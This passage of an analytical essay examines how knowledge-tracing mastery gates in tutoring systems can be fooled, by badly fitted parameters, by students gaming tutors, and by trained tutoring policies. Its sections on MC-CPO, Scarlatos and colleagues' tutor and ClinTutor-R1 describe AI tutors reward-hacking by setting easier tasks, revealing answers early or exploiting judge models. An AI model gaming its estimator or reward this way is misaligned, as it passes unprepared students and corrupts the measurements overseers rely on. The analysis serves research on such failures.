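The fit to slow learners, with G = 0.12 and S = 0.45, shows why. A right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by about 4.5, and a wrong answer only halves them, so one right answer outweighs two wrong ones. Even without the learning step, the estimate tends to rise for any student who gets more than about 31% of exercises right. An estimate of 0.95 then means a 95% probability that the student is in a state where students get 55% of exercises right, which is a weaker standard of mastery than the designer of an algebra gate intended.

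In Corbett and Anderson's work with real students, as Doroudi and Brunskill recount, a model fitted to the whole class overestimated the weaker students, who got less practice than they needed and did worse on the test than the model predicted. Adjusting the parameters to each student's error rate improved the predictions. In later experiments, weaker students still tended to score lower, even though the model rated nearly everyone as having mastered the material.

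Differences in learning speed alone may not explain this. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who learned exactly as the model assumes, half of them slowly (T = 0.05) and half quickly (T = 0.3), and fitted one set of parameters to both groups. The resulting gate passed 5.5% of slow learners before they had the skill, compared with 3.0% when it used the correct parameters for them. A threshold of 0.95 accepts an error rate of about 5%. In these simulations, using the wrong model of how students learn did far more damage than ignoring differences in their speed.

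### When wrong answers raise the estimate

A slip probability (S) of 0.45 is implausible, but with a guess probability (G) of 0.12, a right answer still raises the estimate that the student has the skill. Right answers have this effect as long as students with the skill are more likely to answer correctly than students without it, which means 1 − S > G, or G + S < 1. Van de Sande shows that if G + S exceeds 1, right answers lower the estimate and wrong answers raise it.

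If the guess parameter G is 0.7 and the slip parameter S is 0.5, a wrong answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. Six wrong answers in a row then raise an estimate of 0.5 to above 0.95. A policy that gains from an open gate would therefore gain from the student's failures, and could cause them by setting exercises that are far too hard.

Van de Sande points out that if students do well on the first exercises and worse on later ones, the best fit to the average curve is decreasing, which requires G + S > 1. A tutor that starts with easy exercises and moves on to hard ones could produce that pattern even if every student was learning.

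Fitting can also fail when the model is correct. In *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* (2024), Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro simulated 100 data sets from the model, each with 300 students and 10 questions. The usual fitting algorithm, which starts from random values and improves them step by step, came close to the true parameters in 80 cases and produced degenerate ones in the other 20. They then took one data set that had given a good fit and refitted it from 100 different starting points. Again, 20 of the fits were degenerate, this time because of the starting point alone, since the data were the same.

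### Caps and constraints

The simplest remedy is to cap guess and slip. Ryan Baker, Albert Corbett and Vincent Aleven compared capped and free fits in 2008, using data on 232 students and 253 skills. They found degenerate models for 75% of the skills when the parameters could take any value, and for none when the parameters were capped.

Baker and his co-authors set a stricter standard than G + S < 1, because they also counted a guess or slip probability above one half as nonsensical. The 75% therefore does not mean that wrong answers raised the estimate for three out of four skills. A cap below one half guarantees that a model meets this part of the standard, so the zero is not evidence of whether the capped values were correct.

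The designers also chose the caps partly so that students would need less practice. A lower guess probability makes each right answer raise the mastery estimate more. In van de Sande's example, the estimate passes 0.95 after three right answers in a row with G = 0.3, but takes five with G = 0.53 and everything else the same. If the true guess rate is 0.53, a cap of 0.3 lets the student move on two exercises too early.

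Real guess rates can be that high. The reading program in Beck and Chang's study scored children with a speech recogniser that often accepted misread words, so Beck and Chang set their priors at about 0.68 for guess and 0.06 for slip. These add up to well below 1, so right answers still count as evidence of knowledge, but the model is degenerate by Baker and his co-authors' standard. The code behind the Cognitive Tutors, a family of tutoring programs, allowed a guess probability of at most 0.3. With that cap, a right answer in the reading program would multiply the odds by about 3.1, when the correct factor is 1.4. For a child who could not read the word, the average drift would be almost zero instead of clearly negative, and the learning step would make it positive. A tutor that chose its own exercises could make this worse by picking the ones whose guess rates were most underestimated.

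Developers still cap guess and slip. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that reports the uncertainty in each parameter and lets users supply priors. The package also restricts guess and slip to at most 0.5, because priors alone may not prevent degenerate fits. This limit is looser than the Cognitive Tutors' cap on guess, but still too low for the speech recogniser.

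Shchepakin and colleagues instead derived limits from what the parameters are supposed to mean. They required every right answer to raise the estimate and every wrong answer to lower it, even after the learning step. The first requirement leads to G + S < 1. The second leads to

L₀ > (1 − G)T / (1 − G − S),

so the starting estimate must be above van de Sande's floor. Below the floor, a wrong answer raises the estimate even in a model that is otherwise sensible. In van de Sande's example, a student at 0.05 who answers wrongly moves up to 0.10. A fitting algorithm that enforced both limits recovered parameters close to the true ones from all 100 simulated data sets, including the 20 where the usual algorithm had failed.

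The limit on L₀ closes one of the gaps described earlier. The floor is never lower than T, so T must be smaller than L₀, and a single wrong answer can no longer open a gate that was shut at the start. But the limit also rules out some realistic cases, such as a topic that is new to the whole class. L₀ is then close to zero, and the limit forces the fit to overstate what students already know or understate how quickly they learn.

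Limits of this kind don't correct a wrong model of learning. The model fitted to Doroudi and Brunskill's slow learners passed students who were getting 45% of exercises right, yet its parameters satisfy all of Shchepakin and colleagues' constraints and the 0.5 cap. A much lower cap on slip would have excluded those parameters and made wrong answers count more heavily against mastery.

### Guess and slip that depend on context

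A single pair of guess and slip values per skill cannot be right for every exercise. A multiple-choice question is easier to guess than an open one, and a student who answers in two seconds is more likely to be guessing than one who takes a minute. A tutor's estimator therefore needs guess and slip values that suit each exercise, just as the robot's estimator needed the right probabilities for each kind of scan.

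Baker, Corbett and Aleven proposed a method for this in the same 2008 paper. For each past answer, they used the student's next two answers to calculate the probability that it was a guess or a slip. A right answer followed by two wrong ones, for example, was probably a guess. They then trained a regression to predict these probabilities from what the tutor could record at the time, such as how long the student took and whether they had asked for help. The predictions replaced the fixed values of G and S in the update equations.

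The method reduces degeneracy and predicts answers within the tutor better, but its record on tests outside the tutor is mixed. *Contextual Slip and Prediction of Student Performance After Use of an Intelligent Tutor* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2010) found that how much a student had slipped while using the tutor helped to predict the post-test score, even after accounting for the ordinary mastery estimate. However, calculating the mastery estimate with the context-dependent values did not make it a better predictor. The second result matters more for a gate, because the gate uses the mastery estimate.

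The method also inherits errors from the model it is meant to correct, because it labels past answers as guesses or slips using fitted knowledge-tracing parameters. The regression also describes only the tutor that produced its data, so if a new policy gives hints more freely, a quick right answer may no longer mean what it used to. A simpler variant, which Pradhan and colleagues include in their overview, fits separate guess and slip values for each exercise, but it works only for exercises that enough students have already answered.

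### Parameters that measure something else

A fitted parameter can look sensible and still not measure what its name suggests. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, tested this with a different kind of model, in which mastery of a topic is a number k between 0 and 1 that grows with practice and decays without it. In simplified form,

dk/dt = a(1 − k) − λk,

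where a is the effect of practice and λ is the forgetting rate. They fitted the model to records of 25,000 students and 39 topics from Junyi, an online learning platform. The fitted forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how difficult the topics were. Researchers in the field often take such a correlation as evidence that a parameter is meaningful, and it seems natural that students would forget difficult topics faster.

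Kostanian and Beklaryan then ran four controls. First, they shuffled each student's answers, which removes any trace of forgetting but keeps the error rate for each topic. The correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.83 in the run they compared. Second, they fitted ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing, which has no forgetting rate, and its slip parameter had a correlation of 0.80 with difficulty. Third, they fitted their model with the real time between answers, and its forgetting rates had a correlation of only 0.49 with forgetting measured directly from the data. Fourth, they removed the real times, and this correlation was 0.50.

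Under steady practice, k settles at a/(a + λ), so a higher forgetting rate λ permanently lowers the predicted share of right answers, just as a more difficult topic would. Fitting the model therefore adjusted λ to match each topic's error rate. When Kostanian and Beklaryan kept the real practice schedule but simulated answers with the same forgetting rate for every topic, the fitted rates still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty. Kostanian and Beklaryan could not explain the rest of the original 0.83 correlation.

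Students in the Junyi data did forget. They got 75% of answers right within an hour of last practising a topic, and 59% after more than thirty days. But only 2.4% of answers came after a gap of a day or more, so forgetting had little effect on the fit. A model with a single forgetting rate for all topics predicted answers just as accurately.

Whether the parameters can be recovered depends on how students practise. Kostanian and Beklaryan prove that, for two topics, the data determine every parameter if the schedule includes periods of rest and periods when students practise each topic alone at varying intensity. The proof assumes that mastery can be observed without error. In their tests, an error of 0.01 in observed mastery put the recovered parameters off by 18% on average, and an error of 0.02 put them off by 75%.

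Even a well-designed schedule did not always make it possible to recover forgetting rates from simulated right and wrong answers. At the parameter values Kostanian and Beklaryan first planned to use, the answers carried almost no information about forgetting, and the fit recovered nothing. When they chose values that made forgetting easier to detect, the fitted rates had a correlation of 0.40 with the true ones after allowing for difficulty, and shuffling the answers reduced it to 0.03. A tutor that decides what students practise, and when, therefore also influences how much information its records contain about its own estimator's parameters, which matters if operators later refit the estimator to those records.

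## Could a tutoring policy pass a student who has learned nothing?

Suppose a tutor uses Bayesian knowledge tracing with a starting estimate of 0.2, a learning rate of 0.1, a guess probability of 0.2 and a slip probability of 0.1. None of these values is degenerate, and all are correct for the tutor's ordinary algebra exercises. The tutor unlocks calculus when the estimate reaches the usual threshold of 0.95. Under the update equations of the previous section, three right answers in a row raise the estimate from 0.20 to 0.58, then 0.87, then 0.97, which is enough to unlock calculus.

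A student who knows no algebra gets three ordinary exercises right 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the tutor instead picks exercises that are easy to guess, or adds hints, so that this student gets 80% of answers right, the student gets all three right 51% of the time (0.8³). The estimator doesn't record how easy the exercises were or whether the tutor gave hints, so after three right answers it again outputs 0.97.

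Suppose that 20% of students know algebra at the start, as the estimator assumes, and that nobody learns anything from three exercises. With ordinary exercises, about 4% of the students for whom the gate opens after three answers don't know algebra, which is within the 5% the designer accepted. With the easy exercises, the figure is about 74%.

With the true guess rate of 0.8, the estimator would have multiplied the odds by only 1.125 for each right answer, instead of 4.5. Its estimate after three right answers would have been 0.48, and most of that rise would have come from the learning step. The answers alone would have raised it from 0.20 to 0.26.

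### How easy do the exercises have to be?

Without the learning step, a right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 4.5 and a wrong answer divides them by 8. For a student without the skill who gets a share p of answers right, the drift per exercise is

d = p log 4.5 − (1 − p) log 8,

which turns positive once p exceeds 0.58. A true-or-false question already has a guess rate of 0.5, so a slight hint would be enough.

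| True chance of a right answer without the skill | Drift per exercise (no learning step) | First three answers all right | Three right in a row within ten exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (as assumed) | −1.36 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 0.4 | −0.65 | 6.4% | 31% |
| 0.6 | +0.07 | 22% | 70% |
| 0.8 | +0.79 | 51% | 96% |

The last column matters because, with these parameters, the learning step keeps the estimate above 0.114 however many answers are wrong. From 0.114, three right answers in a row raise it to 0.951, so any run of three right answers opens the gate, whatever the student did before. A student who guesses at the assumed rate and never learns will eventually produce such a run, after 155 exercises on average.

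That is harmless if the estimator's model is accurate, since almost every student would have learned the skill long before then. It is no longer harmless if the tutor sets exercises that teach nothing, because the learning step still raises the estimate after each one. The tutor can therefore make both the estimator's assumed guess rate and its assumed learning rate wrong.

A stricter threshold helps little. With a threshold of 0.99, the gate opens after four right answers in a row instead of three, and a student who knows no algebra gets four of the easy exercises right 41% of the time.

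None of this shows that a trained tutor would learn to assign the easy exercises. That depends on whether it can assign them and whether reaching calculus earns it enough reward.

### The closest existing design

MC-CPO, the tutor that Olukola and Rahimi propose, comes closest to the example. It keeps an estimate K(v) between 0 and 1 for every topic v, and in the main experiments its threshold for prerequisites is 0.7. A neural network gives each action a in state s a score f(s, a), and the policy turns the scores into probabilities:

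π(a | s) = exp f(s, a) / Σ exp f(s, a′) if a is available in s, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over the available actions a′. This is a mask in the sense of the first section, and the tutor trains behind it from the start.

The reward measures engagement only. Alongside it, Olukola and Rahimi define three costs. The first penalises teaching without measurable progress in mastery, the second penalises undemanding actions such as encouragement or hints, and the third penalises engagement that comes without a gain in mastery. Each cost has a budget dᵢ, which is a multiple of the cost that an unconstrained policy runs up. Training seeks the policy that maximises

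J(π) − Σ λᵢ (Jcᵢ(π) − dᵢ),

where Jcᵢ is the expected total of cost i and λᵢ is its adjustable multiplier, as in the first section. This is called primal-dual training, and here the multipliers change more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to them.

Raising K unlocks topics and lowers the first and third costs, so a tutor in training has two reasons to raise it. A designer would want this if K were the student's knowledge, but K is an estimate, and anything that raises the estimate lowers those costs, including easy questions. The second cost works in the opposite direction because it penalizes hints, which can get right answers from a student who lacks the skill.

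### What the safety theorem covers

Olukola and Rahimi prove that the tutor never presents a topic whose prerequisites are unmet, whatever the policy's parameters. In their proof, the mask gives every unavailable action zero probability, and they assume the mask depends only on the state, not on the policy's parameters. They conclude that "the mask cannot be circumvented by policy updates".

The state, however, includes K, and K changes after every action:

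K(t+1) = Φ(K(t), a(t), ξ(t)),

where a(t) is the tutor's action and ξ(t) is the randomness in the student's response. In any given state, the parameters have no effect on the mask. But they do affect which states the tutor reaches, and so which masks it meets along the way. The assumption is true, and it still leaves the policy free to influence when the gate opens.

In the notation of the first section, the theorem establishes that

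P(gated action at t, and b(t) < θ) = 0.

What a teacher wants is a small value for

P(gated action at t, and s(t) outside G),

and the theorem puts no limit on this. In the worked example, the tutor that passes 51% of students who know no algebra satisfies the theorem completely.

Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that their analysis assumes the tutor can observe mastery, that estimation error could let students advance too early, and that performance guarantees may depend on the estimator's calibration. They do not discuss errors that the policy itself produces.

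Another of their theorems concerns training a tutor without the mask and filtering its actions afterwards. They construct a case in which the unconstrained tutor learns to take one highly engaging but forbidden action every time. The filter then blocks the only action the tutor has learned, and its return drops to zero, while a tutor trained behind the mask learns the best of the permitted actions. This is a good argument for training behind the mask, but such training also teaches the tutor how much an open gate adds to its return. A tutor filtered only after training would have no chance to learn this.

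They also state that the set of available topics grows on average as long as expected mastery never falls, but this does not follow. If an estimate is exactly 0.7 and moves to 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, its average stays the same, but the topic is then available only half the time. As in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the result depends on the spread of the estimates as well as their average.

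### MC-CPO's results

One of the smaller experiments has a chain of five topics and an action, labelled "hack", that earns the most engagement and teaches nothing. Mastery in this test is exact, so the estimator cannot be wrong. An unconstrained tutor chose the hack 93% of the time and MC-CPO 30%, with large differences between runs. The mask never blocks the hack, so the improvement came from the costs.

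The main results come from environments that Olukola and Rahimi built from the records of two online platforms, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and a Chinese mathematics platform with a data set named XES3G5M. They measure success with a severity index that multiplies the engagement a tutor earns by the size of the three costs it incurs, so the index is high when both are high.

| | Junyi, unconstrained | Junyi, MC-CPO | XES3G5M, unconstrained | XES3G5M, MC-CPO |
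|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity index | 57.29 | 46.74 | 69.92 | 42.11 |
| Engagement return | 30.21 | 29.27 | 34.64 | 32.26 |
| Mastery gain per episode | 0.729 | 0.862 | 0.796 | 1.226 |
| Cost of missing progress | 0.674 | 0.707 | 0.917 | 0.877 |
| Cost of undemanding actions | 12.378 | 12.378 | 19.019 | 9.693 |
| Cost of engagement without mastery gain | 23.920 | 22.283 | 27.138 | 22.564 |
| Runs that met all three budgets | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

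The mastery gain rose by 18.3% on Junyi and 54.0% on XES3G5M. Olukola and Rahimi present it as an independent measure of how much students learned, but it does not look independent, because K, the only mastery variable in their design, both determines the gain and opens the gate. For Junyi, K is a moving average of the platform's own signals that a student has moved up or down a level, and for XES3G5M it is a moving average of right and wrong answers. The severity index has the same weakness, since two of its three costs depend on K.

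The experiments also involved no students. The policies acted in simulations that used the platforms' records, and there was no separate test of knowledge. A tutor that teaches better and a tutor that has learned to move K would both produce a higher mastery gain. In a simulation where K stands in for the student's knowledge, moving K is the same as teaching, so a false opening cannot occur.

The tutor also mostly failed to keep within its budgets. Olukola and Rahimi set each budget at 90% of the unconstrained tutor's cost and allowed a tolerance of 10%, so a run passed if every cost fell by about 1%. By these figures the budgets were lenient, though Olukola and Rahimi attribute the failure on Junyi to especially tight budgets. On Junyi, the cost of undemanding actions did not change, and the cost of missing progress rose by 5%.

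The 20% on XES3G5M is harder to explain, because all three average costs were within their limits. The reported rate may have been calculated without the tolerance, which would lower the budget for missing progress to 0.825, below the average of 0.877.

The tutor did better in simulations that didn't use platform data. With 25 topics, eight of ten runs met all the budgets. With 15 topics, the costs were also within the limits. But those budgets were 102% of the unconstrained tutor's costs, plus the same 10% tolerance, so a tutor that ignored the constraints would also have passed.

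The unconstrained tutor also has identical figures on XES3G5M and in the 15-topic simulation: a return of 34.64, a severity index of 69.92, and the same three costs to every digit that both tables give. The two environments have different numbers of topics and supposedly different students, so the figures should not match this closely. Perhaps the XES3G5M environment ran on the simulated students and the platform's data had almost no effect, or perhaps the table has the wrong figures. MC-CPO's results do differ between the two environments, but so did the budgets, which could explain the difference. Until someone explains the match, the XES3G5M results are weak evidence about real students.

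Olukola and Rahimi also looked for the same pattern in the raw records. In 26.5% of the Junyi interactions they analysed, and 3.1% of those in XES3G5M, a student answered correctly without a registered gain in mastery. They interpret this as reward hacking in systems already in use. But a platform that requires several right answers before it moves a student up a level will normally produce many such events, so the rates are weak evidence of how the platforms choose their exercises.

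### Noise that the tutor never trained against

To test how much estimation error matters, Olukola and Rahimi added random noise to K, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2. The tutor met its constraints at every noise level, and its return fell by less than 0.4%. They consider a standard deviation of 0.1 realistic and take the result as practical assurance for a tutor that works from estimates.

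They added the noise only after training, so the tutor had no chance to learn from it. The noise was also equally likely to raise or lower K, whatever the tutor did. The test therefore provides little evidence about errors that a policy selects.

Even this unselected noise would open gates if the tutor could repeat the check until it passed. Suppose K is 0.6, the threshold is 0.7, and each check adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One check passes 16% of the time, and at least one of ten passes 82% of the time. The return would not reveal this failure, and would rise if early access to a topic increased engagement. A more informative test would count how many topics students reached before they were ready, which requires a second variable for what they actually know.

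### Right answers without knowledge

The worked example assumed that help could raise a student's share of right answers from 20% to 80% without teaching the student anything. A field experiment shows that help can make students perform much better than their knowledge alone would allow. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in PNAS in 2025).

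In each of the four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without any help. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem. During practice, one group of classes had only books and notes. A second group could also use GPT Base, a plain chat interface to the language model GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions that included the solutions and common mistakes and directed it to give hints and withhold answers.

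An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the effects on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding them to the averages of the group without AI produces these grades:

| Help during practice | Practice grade | Exam grade, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% and lowered exam grades by 17%. Students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked it the same question, it was right only 51% of the time. They compared problems where it often made mistakes with problems where it rarely did, and concluded that wrong answers were not the main cause of the poor exam results. Students had probably relied on it instead of doing the thinking that the practice was for.

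GPT Tutor is a harder case for a gate than GPT Base, although most discussion of the experiment is about the harm from GPT Base. GPT Tutor more than doubled students' practice grades, but their exam grades were statistically indistinguishable from those of the group without AI. Its safeguards protected students from learning less, but didn't keep the practice grades informative. A mastery estimate that treated those grades like unaided work would have gone up the most for the group with GPT Tutor. A policy can therefore inflate an estimate by giving good hints, even if it never hands out answers.

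Asking the students would not have exposed the problem. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better on the exam. The experiment is evidence of a gap between practice grades and learning that a tutoring policy could exploit, but Bastani and colleagues did not train a policy, and no gate depended on the grades.

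Larger data sets show a similar pattern, though the cause is less certain. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied ALEKS, an adaptive mathematics platform, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems where the student must manipulate a graph. On randomly assigned questions in supervised tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85% by the same method.

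Nobody observed the students using chatbots, and the estimate for supervised tests is based on about 6,700 answers, with a confidence interval from a 2% to a 44% fall. But it is hard to think of a change in the curriculum or the students that would push the two kinds of test in opposite directions. The guess rate on word problems therefore differs between supervised and unsupervised work, and an estimator that uses one value for both will be wrong for at least one of them, even if the tutor does nothing.

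Students sometimes learn from help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI acquired more knowledge in the same amount of time and did better on unaided tests, both immediately and a week later. However, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that AI help harmed unaided work. A right answer after a hint may therefore reflect new knowledge or only the hint. An estimator would lose evidence of learning if it ignored assisted answers, but would pass students too early if it gave them full weight.

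### Tutors trained to get right answers

Does training lead tutors to such methods? The clearest example is in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, where Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write a tutor's next message in a conversation about a mathematics problem. A knowledge-tracing model predicted how likely the student was to answer the next message correctly, and GPT-4o, another language model, graded the message for good teaching. The average of the two scores determined which candidate messages the tutor was trained to prefer.

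After training, the predicted chance of a right answer from the student was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for human tutors. The trained tutor's grade for teaching was almost the same as GPT-4o's. Scarlatos and colleagues examined the messages and found that the tutor raised the predicted chance mainly by setting easier tasks.

In one conversation, a student was struggling to work out a shop's profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o explained half of the solution and asked for the total profit, and the predicted chance of a right answer was 0.59. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?", and the predicted chance of a right answer was 0.84.

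That may well be good teaching, since a confused student often needs a smaller step. The tasks were usually more than simple arithmetic, and the teaching grade was meant to discourage oversimplification. When the researchers gave the prediction more weight in training, predicted success generally rose and the teaching grade generally fell. Smaller steps are a problem for a gate because a student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding profit. If the estimator recorded the answer as evidence about profit, using the guess rate of an ordinary profit question, the estimate would rise too far. This could happen even if nothing in the training mentioned the gate.

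The study can't show whether anyone learned more. It involved no real students, and the model that predicted success during training also measured it afterwards. That model was based on conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the students. Two volunteers ranked the trained tutor's messages as most likely to lead to a right answer, but their rankings of individual messages hardly agreed. Scarlatos and colleagues say that tests with real students must come next.

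A cruder method is to give away the answer. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a tutor whose reward combines how often a simulated student solves the problem after the conversation with grades for teaching from several language-model judges. The designers would expect the tutor to give away many answers if only the solve rate counted.

In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor to lead groups of simulated medical students through a diagnosis by asking questions. In early experiments, the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal it too early. The groups' apparent success rose, although the students had done less of the reasoning. The researchers call this the spoiler shortcut but do not report how often it occurred.

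A second shortcut appeared when the reward emphasised a friendly tone. The tutor became reluctant to correct students who proposed something dangerous. Both shortcuts would inflate a mastery estimate, the first by supplying right answers and the second by letting wrong ones pass.

Their remedy was a more detailed reward, in which a judge model separately scores the tutor's questions, its analysis of each student and its medical accuracy. A serious failure of safety or format cancels the other scores and brings a large penalty. The share of responses that incurred the penalty fell from 8–12% early in training to less than 2% later. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the tutor learned the boundaries, but it could also have learned what the judge overlooks, although three medical educators who rated 100 conversations also scored the finished tutor highly. Two hundred medical students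 liked the tutor too, but the study did not test what they had learned, which He and colleagues say longer trials must establish.

Language models can drift towards bad tutoring without any such reward. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on tutoring in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Their average rate of pedagogical failures was 17.7% when a student sent a single message and 77.8% over longer conversations. The simulated students gradually increased the pressure to provoke failures, so these are not rates for ordinary use. They still suggest that checking single replies would miss much of what reaches an estimator over a whole lesson.

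All of these training methods rely on a learned model to judge the tutor or stand in for the student. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of the field, calls such a model "part of the method, not a neutral instrument". The only way to tell whether a tutor has exploited the model is to measure the students' knowledge by other means.

A limited search of the tutoring literature found no study that trains a policy with a learned gate on its actions and separately measures the true state. The closest is *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains a tutor on measured learning gain, the student's improvement relative to how much there was left to learn. A conversation passes the gate only if a language model judges that the tutor said nothing false and did not give away the solution. This gate controls the reward but does not restrict what the tutor can say. A tutor that misled the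 language model could collect a reward it had not earned, but it would not unlock a lesson the student wasn't ready for.

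## Do learners behind a mastery gate raise the estimate without learning?

Students behind a mastery gate often want it to open whether or not they have learned anything, because they can then finish the lesson. Their answers also determine the estimate. Researchers have observed such students for decades, so there is far more evidence about them than about trained tutoring policies.

### Gaming the system

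Gaming the system means trying to get through a learning program by exploiting its regularities instead of thinking about the material. One common form is hint abuse, in which a student asks for hints in quick succession until the last one gives the answer. Another is trying answers in turn, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, until the program accepts one. As Baker recounts in *Gaming the System*, researchers first reported the behaviour in 1973, among students using teletype terminals. One of Baker's colleagues doubted it was worth studying, because students in her laboratory stopped gaming when she told them to. In real classrooms, students typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

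*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) measured how common gaming was and how it related to learning. Seventy students aged about 12 to 14 used a tutor on scatterplots for two class periods. Two observers watched the students one at a time, for 20 seconds each, in an order fixed before the class. To avoid influencing the students, they watched from the corner of the eye while appearing to look at someone else. They recorded gaming if a student made several rapid, systematic errors or requests for help within the 20 seconds.

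Gaming took up 3% of the students' time, and the observers saw 24% of the students do it at least once. The true share of students who gamed was probably higher, because the observers checked on each student only about eight times. A student who gamed 10% of the time would have only a 57% chance of being seen doing it in eight observations.

Students who gamed more scored lower on the post-test, with a correlation of −0.38. Controlling for the pre-test and general academic achievement only reduced this to −0.34. Lost time doesn't seem to explain it, since students spent 11% of their time chatting about other things, and chatting had no significant relationship with their scores. The students who gamed most also knew the least at the start, so the most useful comparison is with students who had similar pre-test scores:

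| Students | Number | Pre-test | Post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed more than 10% of the time | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, similarly low pre-test | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All students never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The 24-point gap between the first two rows is large, but it depends on eight students and was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). Gaming may also have been a sign of something else that harmed learning, such as a habit of avoiding difficult steps.

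The study did not compare the tutor's mastery estimates with the post-test, so it does not show whether gaming raised the estimates above what the students knew, which is what matters for a gate. The estimates for students who gamed may have been as low as their post-test scores, in which case the gate was working.

### How common gaming is, and when it does no harm

Later studies found very different amounts of gaming. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, report that gaming made up about 3–10% of recorded activity in many past studies, and 20–40% in tutors that guide students through each step and offer hints. Lesson design seems to matter more than students' own traits. In an earlier study the paper cites, design features such as abstract hints explained up to 56% of the variation in gaming,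 more than five times as much as student traits did.

Their own study suggests that students who game the tutor are still engaged. Ten students talked aloud while using a chemistry tutor, and the researchers divided the logs into stretches of eight actions. During stretches with gaming, students spoke more (105 words on average, compared with 74), were more likely to read hints and notice errors, and were less likely to plan. Ten students are too few to show how common this is, but the pattern fits students working out how to get past the software.

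Some students game a tutoring system and still learn normally. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues separated these students from those who gamed and learned little. Their 2004 group gamed 88% more often than their 2003 group, but a smaller share of those who gamed learned poorly. Gaming can even help, because a student who skips to the final hint may study it as a worked example.

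A mastery gate can also make gaming look beneficial when it is not. Huang, Dang and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, applied an existing detector to 129 students using an algebra tutor. The detector labelled 18% of actions as gaming, compared with 3.5% and 6.8% in other mathematics tutors. Gaming was not associated with learning, and in one version of the tutor, students who gamed more did better on the post-test.

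Huang and colleagues found that the order of the exercises made stronger students appear to game the tutor more. Questions with drop-down menus attracted the most gaming, and this version of the tutor kept them for later units. Stronger students passed the gates sooner, so they saw more of these questions. A measure of gaming that adjusted for the type of exercise was more closely associated with poor learning in three data sets.

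### Which tactics get past the scoring rules

Many tutoring systems count only a student's first response to each exercise and treat a request for a hint as a wrong answer. Under these rules, the best-known forms of gaming usually lower the estimate.

Take the tutor from the previous section, whose gate opens after any run of three right answers. A student who clicks through the hints on every exercise drops from 0.2 to 0.13 after the first and never passes. For other students without the skill, the time it takes to get three right first responses in a row depends on the tactic:

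| What a student without the skill does | Chance that the first response is right | Exercises needed for three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks through the hints | 0% | Never happens |
| Tries four options in turn | 25% | 84 on average |
| Tries two options in turn | 50% | 14 on average |
| Finds the answer elsewhere, or remembers it from last time | 100% | 3 |

If the tutor counted the final answer instead of the first, every tactic in the table would open the gate after three exercises. The scoring rules therefore do a lot to protect the estimate, but only from gaming after the first response. They don't protect it if the student already has the answer when the exercise begins.

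The rules also penalize honest students. Suppose a student who knows algebra has an estimate of 0.87 and needs one more right answer to pass. If the student asks for a hint to check something, the estimate falls to 0.52 and passing now takes two right answers. This gives students a reason to seek help where the software can't record it. In the 2004 classrooms, students who gamed more also talked more to teachers and classmates about the material (a correlation of 0.37). They may have been collecting answers, although Baker and colleagues point out that teachers may have approached students they saw gaming.

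Students can also get past the gate by waiting. Baker and colleagues note that a tutor eventually runs out of exercises and repeats old ones, and that teachers sometimes move students on so that they don't fall too far behind the class. In the second case, the student gets past the gate without raising the estimate.

### A tutor whose students found the gaps

Students of Kupei, a learning platform for Chinese schoolchildren, used both of the tactics in the table's last row. *A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System* (Li, Zou and colleagues) describes the platform's gate, which uses Bayesian knowledge tracing to estimate mastery. After three exercises on a concept, a student with an estimate above 95% moves on, one below 80% stops and has to review the material, and anyone in between gets two more exercises.

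Some students kept entering random answers in practice sets until earlier questions reappeared, then answered them correctly from memory or from the platform's record of their past work. Others opened a practice set to see the questions, quit, found the answers elsewhere, and returned within ten minutes to enter them. Over 15 days, 93 of 343 mathematics students and 155 of 345 English students gamed the platform in one of these ways.

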